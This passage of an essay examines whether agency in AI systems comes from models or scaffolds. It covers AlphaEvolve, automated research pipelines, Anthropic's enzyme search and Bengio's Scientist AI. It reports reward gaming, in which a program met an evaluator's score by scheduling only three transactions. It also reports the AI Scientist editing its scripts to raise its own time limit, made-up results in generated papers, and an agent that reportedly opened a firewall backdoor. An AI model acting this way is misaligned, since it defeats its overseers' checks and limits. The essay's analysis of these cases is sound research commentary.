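This advantage depends on two conditions. The first change must raise the score by itself, or the loop won't select it. The changes must also be too hard for the model to make together, because a model that can write the whole program in one reply gains little from the loop.

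### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, also at Google DeepMind, kept the basic loop and rebuilt most of what was inside it.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro |
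| Model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs with scores and output, instructions, background papers |
| Objectives | One | One or several |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |

The user marks the parts of the code that may change, and the model replies with passages to replace and the new code for each. Flash, the faster model, produces most of the proposals, while Pro occasionally supplies better ones. The models also write some of the prompt's instructions, and these instructions evolve in a separate database. To save time, the system runs easy tests on new programs first and runs more demanding tests only on the promising ones.

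Scoring programs on several measures often helped even when only one of them mattered. Novikov and colleagues suggest this is because programs that do well on different measures are built differently, which gives the model more varied examples.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Early programs may be good at making large gains from a random start, and later ones at making fine adjustments. Much of the search is therefore ordinary numerical computation between calls to the model.

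Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny. In the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. It also lowered a bound in a Paul Erdős problem about overlapping functions from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

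The practical results were more valuable. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine by 23% on average, which cut the training time of Gemini, the model family AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%.

The ablations covered two problems, finding small matrix-multiplication algorithms and kissing numbers, with three runs per setting. Results got worse on both when the researchers removed the background information from the prompt, or when they removed evolution so that every proposal started from the original program. On the matrix problem, results also got worse when only a small model wrote the proposals, when the models could not rewrite their own instructions, and when only one function could change. These tests show that a loop helped, but not that it had to be so elaborate,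 because Novikov and colleagues did not try a loop that simply kept the best program.

### Small matrices and the general exponent

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using his method twice on 4 × 4 matrices, first on blocks and then inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a method that needed fewer multiplications, worked for ordinary or complex numbers, and could be reused on blocks in the same way. AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical search program and greatly improved it in 15 successive changes.

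AlphaEvolve's discovery did not affect the record for very large matrices, which is measured by how fast the number of operations grows with matrix size. If a method multiplies *k* × *k* matrices with *r* multiplications, applying it repeatedly to blocks multiplies *n* × *n* matrices with roughly n^(log r / log k) operations. Strassen's method gives an exponent of about 2.807, and AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices give 2.792. Other methods had already lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024.

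In autumn 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. An October paper showed that 9/4 is achievable, and other researchers have since proved this independently, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A November paper proved that no lower exponent is achievable, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean. Shpilka (2026) writes out the faster algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

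The theorem doesn't settle the 4 × 4 case that AlphaEvolve worked on. The November paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices of every size, but for 4 × 4 matrices this comes to only 12. AlphaEvolve's search could not have found the lower bound on the exponent either, because its evaluator counts the multiplications in a particular algorithm, and no number of examples can prove that a better algorithm doesn't exist.

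### When a loop beats repeated sampling

Researchers have since compared three ways of using the same model. Repeated sampling runs the same prompt many times and keeps the best answer. A minimal loop keeps the best program so far and prompts the model to improve it. A full evolutionary system adds archives, islands and rules for choosing parents.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, found that the minimal loop was often enough. When the task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, only versions of the minimal loop reached the top score. With an open-weight model of 20 billion parameters, the loop reached a sum of 2.63598, just above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586, in 14 rounds of 512 replies, which took less than five hours. It also did best on the Erdős problem. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of numbers,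 it did no better than repeated sampling. They ran each method only three times per problem and used a different model for each problem, so it is hard to say why the third came out differently.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which tested 30 scaffolds on 12 combinations of model and problem and used more than 3.1 million model replies. No scaffold reliably beat the baseline, the minimal loop, across the whole set, which is evidence against the extra machinery. The best candidate was nearly as simple as the baseline and returned to a random earlier program 20% of the time. It beat the baseline on most of the combinations in 91% of statistical resamples, but the advantage was not significant after a correction for the number of scaffolds tested. The full recipe of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation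 of AlphaEvolve, beat the baseline on most of the combinations in only 3% of resamples.

Repeated sampling without any loop is a weaker baseline, but it still does surprisingly well. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, another open-source evolutionary system, on four of them. A simple sequential method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Because of the cost, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a few of these results could be luck.

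The same researchers found clearer signs that feedback matters when they tested ten machine-learning competitions. They compared both methods with AIDE, the scaffold METR had used on research problems. Repeated sampling matched or beat AIDE in two competitions, and the sequential method did so in six. A first attempt at training a classifier usually leaves a lot to fix, and each repair tends to raise the score, so a sequential method can build on earlier attempts.

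AlphaEvolve kept a large lead on the 11-dimensional kissing number, with a lower bound of 593 compared with 438 for the two simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

Expert guidance can matter more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved a bound for a problem in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, and all three of their search methods then reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Hints in the prompt had a similar effect on circle packing, where ShinkaEvolve found the best known bound in all three runs with its usual expert advice but in only one of three without it.

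*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Simpler methods can match both of those full evolutionary systems, so this result doesn't show that CodeEvolve would beat a minimal loop.

Rankings also change with the number of runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data between cloud computing centres, EvoX ranked last when judged on one run and first when each method could keep the best of its 40. Most papers report one to three runs, too few to show which method is better.

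Records of such runs suggest why simple loops do so well. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, with 100 rounds per run. The most common edit changed a numerical setting. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines an earlier edit had deleted. The best program was a median of six steps from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. Most of the budget went into dead ends, and a loop that keeps one good program can collect four or six improvements without an archive.

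### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Evolutionary search can also be applied to an agent's own scaffold. This idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will improve its performance. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects some as parents and has each edit its own code. It then tests the new agents and adds the working ones to the archive. An agent that is better at editing code should also be better at improving itself.

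Only the agents' code can change, while the archive and the rules for selecting parents are fixed, so people still supply the goal and the persistence. Later systems have loosened these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem.

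Evolving a scaffold is harder than evolving a cap set because the scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design scaffolds that help a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer math competition questions. On new questions, the scaffold chosen by each method did worse than a majority vote, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The chosen scaffolds were more than 10 points less accurate on the new questions than on the questions used to select them, while the majority vote dropped by about 5 points.

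Chance explains much of this. The researchers' figures imply that with three attempts per question, a score typically varies by about 2 points. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds with more attempts, one found by repeated sampling did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. These were question-answering scaffolds, so the result doesn't refute the Darwin Gödel Machine, but any system that selects agents by benchmark score runs the same risk.

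### Why the evaluator must be cheap and reliable

An evaluator that takes one second per proposal can score 20,000 proposals in under six hours. If each evaluation took 20 minutes, the limit for FunSearch, the same work would take one processor about nine months. FunSearch could score two million programs because it ran 160 evaluators in parallel for two days, which allowed about 14 seconds per program. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing per program, but only because it needs far fewer programs. Experiments that people must carry out by hand are too slow for either system.

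The evaluator's reliability matters even more when real improvements are rare. Suppose again that one proposal in 10,000 is a real improvement, and that the evaluator wrongly accepts one bad proposal in 1,000. Among 20,000 proposals, there will be about two real improvements and about 20 bad proposals that the evaluator accepts. The loop will probably keep one of the bad proposals and build on it.

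Oved and colleagues found an extreme case in a task to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finished as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three transactions and scored more than four times as high as any complete schedule. The method that produced this program found the trick in two of its 40 runs. A longer search is more likely to find such a flaw, so an evaluator that seems reliable after ten proposals may not be reliable enough for 10,000.

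Tests that are too narrow can cause less obvious errors. Pelleriti and colleagues took the winning programs from a set of programming contests and rescored them on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their gains on the public tests did not carry over to the hidden tests.

Constructions in mathematics largely avoid these problems. A short program can check a proposed cap set exactly, by testing whether any pair has a third member that completes a line. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounds the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers, so a method that is only approximately right doesn't count.

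### Is there any agency in the model?

FunSearch comes closer than most cases to satisfying premise 1, that the model had no agent training. Codey and StarCoder were code-writing models from 2023, and nothing suggests they were trained to act in a loop. Premise 3, that the scaffold supplies no problem-solving, goal or persistence of its own, fails almost completely. The model supplies only the ideas, while the evaluator defines the goal and judges the results, the database serves as memory, and the loop continues regardless of what the model writes.

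The University of Virginia's *Module*, a course page on coding agents, points out that the model in AlphaEvolve sees its prompt once, writes an edit and stops. It can't test the edit or try again after a failure. Success therefore shows that the model is competent at improving code but gives little evidence of goal-directedness or persistence, which the task doesn't require. Random edits also made progress in FunSearch's loop, so progress there doesn't require latent agency.

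One can reply that the argument should look for agency in the combined system, which works towards a goal for hours or days, keeps what succeeds, abandons what fails and needs no one to approve its steps. The three-transaction schedule is a typical example of what people fear from autonomous systems, since it met the stated target in a way nobody wanted. For a safety tester, it may not matter that no single call to the model contained a plan. Beck and colleagues' loop is simple, and it works with models that anyone can download.

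This reply is right about the system, but it doesn't support the claim of latent agency, because it shows that a system can pursue a goal even if the model has no such capacity. It also overstates how independent the system is. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to many more problems, the user typically supplies the evaluator. The commercial version also needs a working program and a way to score it, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. People supervise the project closely by changing what the evaluator rewards, although nobody supervises the individual steps of a run.

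Newer designs give the model more to do. In March 2026 NVIDIA introduced AVO, which replaces the single reply with a coding agent. The agent can test an edit, look for the cause of a slowdown and try several ideas before it submits anything. Success in AVO would depend partly on how well the model plans and recovers from failures, so it would be better evidence of agency in the model, though not evidence that the agency was latent.

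## The AI Scientist and other automated research pipelines

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve programs that an evaluator can score. Most research has no such evaluator, so someone has to choose a question, decide which experiment comes next and judge whether the result is true and worth knowing. Since 2024 several groups have built scaffolds that let language models make some of these decisions. A system can go from an idea to a finished paper without human help while following steps that a programmer wrote, so judging its latent agency requires knowing whether the model or the programmer made each decision.

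### Sakana AI's AI Scientist

The AI Scientist came from the Japanese company Sakana AI and two universities, Oxford and British Columbia. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a program that always runs the same four stages:

1. The model receives a template, which is a small working machine-learning experiment written by people. It proposes variations, rates them, and searches a database of papers to weed out ideas that already exist.
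2. A coding assistant edits the template and runs the experiment. If the code crashes or runs out of time, the error goes back to the model, for up to four attempts. The model then sees the results and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds.
3. The model writes the paper section by section and looks up references.
4. The model reviews the paper, using a conference's review form.

Each paper cost less than $15 to produce. The automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 65% at predicting which past conference submissions had been accepted, compared with 66% for human reviewers, and it scored a few of the system's papers above the acceptance threshold for a leading conference. But the comparison with human reviewers used papers written by people, so it doesn't show that the automated reviewer can spot the mistakes language models make, such as an invented result in fluent prose.

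*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports an independent test of the system in which 42% of experiments failed because of coding errors. The system classed well-known techniques as new, including splitting training data into small batches. Its papers cited a median of five works, mostly old ones, and some contained made-up numbers or placeholder text. The evaluators compared the quality to that of a rushed undergraduate paper. Each paper cost $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work.

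The system also changed its own run scripts, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces some of the edits. When one experiment exceeded the time limit the developers had set for each run, the model tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. This takes very little agency, even though it looks like an agent escaping its constraints. The scaffold had reported a timeout and prompted the model to edit code until the error went away, and raising the limit is one of the shortest edits that might do that.

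Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, removed the human-written templates because these limited the system to topics with existing code. They had also found the first version's experiments short-sighted. The new version builds a tree in which each node is a version of the experiment with its results. It debugs nodes that crash and refines nodes that work, and the best node of one stage becomes the starting point for the next. The stages are fixed and run from a first working version to tests with parts removed. The method resembles AIDE, the scaffold METR used on machine-learning research problems.

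The team submitted three of the new system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 from human reviewers, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. These scores are better evidence than a score from an automated reviewer. However, people had given the system the workshop's topic and picked the three papers from a larger set, and workshops accept a much higher share of submissions than the main conference does. Sakana thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

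### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini 2.0 model, takes a research goal written by a scientist and uses copies of the model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. It runs no experiments, so people have to test the hypotheses. The pseudocode in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a supervisor that assigns tasks to the copies. One copy generates hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists, and another reviews them. A third ranks them in a tournament, a fourth rewrites the top five, and a fifth turns the criticisms into general feedback and a final report.

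The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If the higher-rated hypothesis loses, its rating drops by 0.76 × K, where K sets the size of the adjustments. With K at 32, a common value in chess, that is about 24 points. Pairings favour new hypotheses and those with similar ratings, because their matches are the most informative.

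Dividing the work in this way is meant to counter a weakness of single agents. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which describes a newer pipeline, argues that a model tends to confirm its own hypotheses because it has no incentive to disprove them. That pipeline holds debates before and after the experiments, each among three copies of a model in different roles. But all the judges in Co-Scientist's tournament are still Gemini. A hypothesis earns a high rating by winning arguments judged by that model, so a plausible but false hypothesis could be rated as highly as a true one.

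Laboratory tests were therefore essential, and Gottweis and colleagues report three:

- For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might work. Specialists chose which ones to test, and some of those stopped cancer cells growing in the laboratory at doses that patients could receive.
- For liver fibrosis, or scarring, it proposed new drug targets. Drugs aimed at some of them reduced scarring in liver tissue grown from human cells.
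- For a question about how a family of mobile DNA elements spreads between species of bacteria, its top-ranked hypothesis matched the unpublished findings of a team at Imperial College London. The elements pick up tails from various viruses that infect bacteria.

The third result is the most striking, but the Imperial team had given Co-Scientist one of the team's own papers, from 2023, which already reported that these elements take viral tails. Co-Scientist still had to take the last step, which the team had needed years to reach and confirm. The leukaemia result has no control group, and since many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, specialists working without Co-Scientist might have picked equally good ones.

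In all three tests, people chose the question and ran the experiments. The model contributed knowledge and judgement in many short calls, none of which required it to keep a project going.

### A verification loop for olympiad proofs

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) measured how much a fixed loop can add on a task done without tools or interaction with the outside world. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had six problems, each requiring a written proof and worth up to seven points.

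The program has the model write a solution and then improve it. The prompt requires the model to state whether its solution is complete or partial, so it can submit a partial solution without presenting it as complete. A second prompt has the same model act as a verifier and list critical errors and gaps in the argument. The model then revises its proof, and the verifier checks it again. The program accepts a proof that passes five checks in a row and abandons one that still has major errors after ten rounds.

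| Model | Best of 32 answers, share of points | With the loop, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

Five complete solutions are worth 35 of the 42 points, the threshold for a gold medal that year. The uplift is therefore between 45 and 62 percentage points over a baseline that selected from 32 attempts, so repetition alone can't explain it. But the budgets weren't matched, since the loop may make dozens of long calls in one run and can restart after a failure. In the first version of the paper, Huang and Yang also gave the model short hints to try induction on one problem and coordinates on another.

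The five checks matter because one check is unreliable. Suppose the checks are independent. If the verifier misses the flaw in a bad proof half the time, the proof passes all five only 3% of the time. If it wrongly faults a correct proof 10% of the time, that proof passes all five 59% of the time, and otherwise the loop continues. Real checks are less independent, because a model may miss the same flaw every time.

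The loop therefore revealed much competence that single answers had not shown. But as in Agentless, the model never chose what to do next, so the result is not evidence of latent agency.

### The Claude enzyme search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that biologists usually search for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, with fixed pipelines that sort genes by features chosen in advance. They used agents because such pipelines miss any oddity outside those features and experts can't read billions of sequences by eye.

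*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team gave Claude Mythos 5, running in Claude Code, one research brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 949 sessions and 21.5 hours without human input. It collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and produced 19 reports for people to read.

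The main finding was outside the planned analysis. An agent reading the raw DNA sequence next to the gene for an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, but Anthropic doesn't yet know what the new system does or whether the enzyme is active.

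Noticing the repeats and following them up are different abilities. Yoon and colleagues trace the noticing to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, so it shows competence, like recognising a face. The follow-up is better evidence of agency, because the agent left its task without being told to and had to decide which comparisons would show whether the pattern was new.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes Anthropic's claim to have made the discovery first. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team had published nothing on the repeats but had shared its work with Claude while writing code and drafts. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts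 and that its biologists can't see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why* (2026).

Anthropic's accounts differ in how much they emphasize the human role. Its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), credits its scientists with "only high-level direction". The technical report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, describes a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the discovery was "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's.

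Whether the model found the pattern first matters less for judging its agency than whether it was guided. If it had no access to the Copenhagen work, finding the pattern second took as much skill as finding it first. But if the brief had pointed it towards repeats or phages, the find would be weaker evidence of agency. Some biologists consider the find minor. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites the view that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. By that standard, the agents left the harder part of the discovery to people.

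Another of Anthropic's biology projects left the model less to decide. People wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words for a run in which Claude designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude then worked alone, choosing where on each target to bind and screening the candidates. A prompt that long resembles the manual that the clerk from the first section would need, so the people who wrote it probably did some of the problem-solving.

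Fixed code can also do some steps better than an agent. Anthropic's *agents in biology* reports that when several agents fetched viral sequences from a public database, even the strongest models made too many errors to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the agents could call an ordinary retrieval program.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns a polynomial p of degree d whose variables are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in p when that bit flips. If p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, for example, flipping x₄ always changes p by 0.5, so x₄ has an influence of 0.25, while x₃ has an influence of 0.01. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if p varies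 by a reasonable amount, some bit must have an influence of at least 1 over a fixed power of d, however many bits there are.

The conjecture matters for quantum computing because a quantum computer that reads its input T times answers yes with a probability that is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it by reading the most influential bit, fixing its value and repeating until the polynomial is almost constant. If there is always an influential bit, as conjectured, this takes few steps, so quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings than ordinary ones.

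PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes an in-house research system that ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day of the run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. People then set the system to work on related problems, and while working on these it improved the result twice. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote an exposition of it.

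Success is unusually easy to judge here because Lean checks every step, and people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture. It is much less clear how much the model and the scaffold each contributed. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, accepts the proof but writes that he doesn't know what the scaffold contributed. A three-day run could have come either from a model that made a long-term plan, abandoned bad approaches and built up lemmas, or from a program that requested thousands of short attempts and kept whatever Lean accepted, much as FunSearch does with cap sets.

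### Which results needed autonomy

| System | Who chose the question | Who decided the next step | Who judged success | When people intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | The model, within a human template or topic | A fixed program, with the model planning experiments | The model, then workshop reviewers for version 2 | Before the run, and to pick papers for submission |
| Co-Scientist | Scientists | A supervisor following set procedures | The model, then laboratory tests | To choose candidates and test them |
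| Olympiad pipeline | The olympiad | A fixed program | The model as verifier | To give two hints, in the first version |
| Enzyme search | People chose the enzyme family, agents the leads | The agents | Reviewing agents, then biologists | After 21.5 hours |
| Aaronson-Ambainis proof | People | PSI's system, in an unknown division between model and code | Lean, then outside experts | After the first proof, to set further problems |

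A fixed pipeline produced the olympiad proofs. Co-Scientist is also close to a fixed pipeline, since it uses the same cycle of proposing, reviewing and ranking whatever the hypotheses are about. The AI Scientist left the model some choice over experiments, but outside examiners found much of the trouble in those choices, and version 2 improved on them partly by adding a search procedure. The AI Scientist's complete papers show that a program can take a model that is weak at research through every stage of a project.

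The enzyme search is the only case in which an unplanned decision clearly led to the result. Even there, a pipeline could have found the repeats if its designers had included a repeat detector, or had a model check the DNA beside every unusual enzyme for anything odd. The agents' advantage was that nobody had to think of these steps beforehand. One discovery doesn't show how often unplanned decisions lead to results. A fair test would compare the agents with a pipeline that has the same model and token budget but reads every sequence in a fixed order.

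The natural test for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof is to run the same model in a bare loop with only Lean. If it still found a proof, the planning and persistence would be the model's own. Easy checking may matter as much as autonomy, since Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in fields where verification is relatively fast.

Neither 2026 result can show that the agency was latent. Anthropic says the work of the team behind the enzyme search ranges from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments, so the model may have been trained on this kind of work.

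## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals inside an explicit scaffold

In the automated research pipelines, it was often hard to tell whether the model or the surrounding code had made a decision. Scientist AI is designed to make that clear. Its model only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and human-readable code makes every choice about what to do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025. So far the design consists of requirements and proofs, so it offers an argument about latent agency but no experimental evidence.

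The design is a response to what LawZero calls implicit agency, goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not be visible in a system's answers. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* gives an example from the Chinese company Alibaba, where researchers reported that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a backdoor in the company's firewall.

### Three pillars of agency

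Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent and have none.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing.

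This differs from the goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues measured in Blocksworld, which took the goal as given.

Bengio and colleagues claim that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances, so removing any one of them is enough to prevent it. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is designed to have no goals, and its only affordance is to report probabilities. The design restricts both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails.

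The claim holds for a whole system, though, and a scaffold can add back what the designers left out of the model. The same paper points out that a pretrained model, which only imitates human text, has no goals of its own. If a scaffold puts a goal in the prompt, the model writes roughly what a person with that goal would write. METR ran the pretrained GPT-4 in much this way, and it completed 5% of the tasks.

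Bengio and colleagues also consider how a pure question-answerer might become an agent by accident:

- If its training rewarded long-term accuracy, a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable. They would therefore train it only on a fixed set of data.
- If a question assumes something impossible, its conditional probability is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, which leaves room for a hidden influence. They would reject such questions.
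- An agent needs somewhere to keep its goal, so the model would start afresh on every query. A hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of a question.
- A theory that explains the data well could have a hidden agenda built in. The design gives longer theories a lower starting probability, and ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory about a thousand times less likely.

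The last argument applies to theories that someone could write down. It is less reassuring about the neural network that approximates them, because the network's errors could follow a pattern that appears in no written theory.

### How the Predictor would learn

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, called the Predictor, in more detail. The first step is to change how the training data record their sources. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

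Ordinary pretraining on a story about a machine that resists being switched off teaches a model to write similar text. The Predictor would learn only that somebody wrote the story. The design treats the truth of a claim as a separate question, and requires the system to consider the claim's truth as one possible reason someone made it.

The second step is to train the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves after one has taken all the evidence into account. If P₀ is the probability before seeing the data *D*, the target for a statement *y* in a context *x* is

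P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose half of such products are safe, and companies claim safety for 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. The company's statement then raises the probability that its product is safe from 50% to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. A system that imitated the company's text would repeat that the product is safe.

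No computer can do this calculation exactly for every statement about the world, so a neural network approximates it. A second component, the Explainer, suggests sets of intermediate statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several sets. Bengio and colleagues call the target "honest", meaning calibrated and not strategic, but it can still be wrong if the data are poor.

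### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor could be accurate and still steer events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who has to forecast Brazil's World Cup results while playing for Brazil. The footballer can predict a defeat and then deliberately play badly to make it happen.

Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Developers may not reward an answer because it pleased a user, or choose between two saved versions of the model because one led to better results after release. This rules out the reward used in agent training. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If developers later observe an answer's effects, they may add them to the data for a new training run, but only as another fact for the Predictor to explain.

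They also define this "consequence-invariance" as a symmetry. Consider a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where a published forecast affects the chance of moving up. Swapping up and down gives a mirror image of this world that was equally likely beforehand. If *b(z)* is the upward push that the forecasts give at position *z*, a predictor that treats both worlds alike must satisfy

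b(−z) = −b(z)

Such a predictor cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, because mirroring leaves that goal unchanged. The symmetry therefore excludes many hidden goals but not all of them. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, but not every imperfect model along the way, and they concede that the symmetry is hard to verify from a model's behaviour.

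### A scaffold that holds the choices

The Predictor only outputs a probability. A scaffold determines whether to release the answer, call a tool or do something else. Bengio and colleagues require all the scaffold's criteria to be explicit and open to audit.

One of those criteria is a guardrail against harm. Before releasing an answer *q*, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate the probability of a harmful event *H* twice, once supposing that it releases the answer and once supposing that it doesn't. It then compares the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(p / (1 − p)):

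Δ = log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld)

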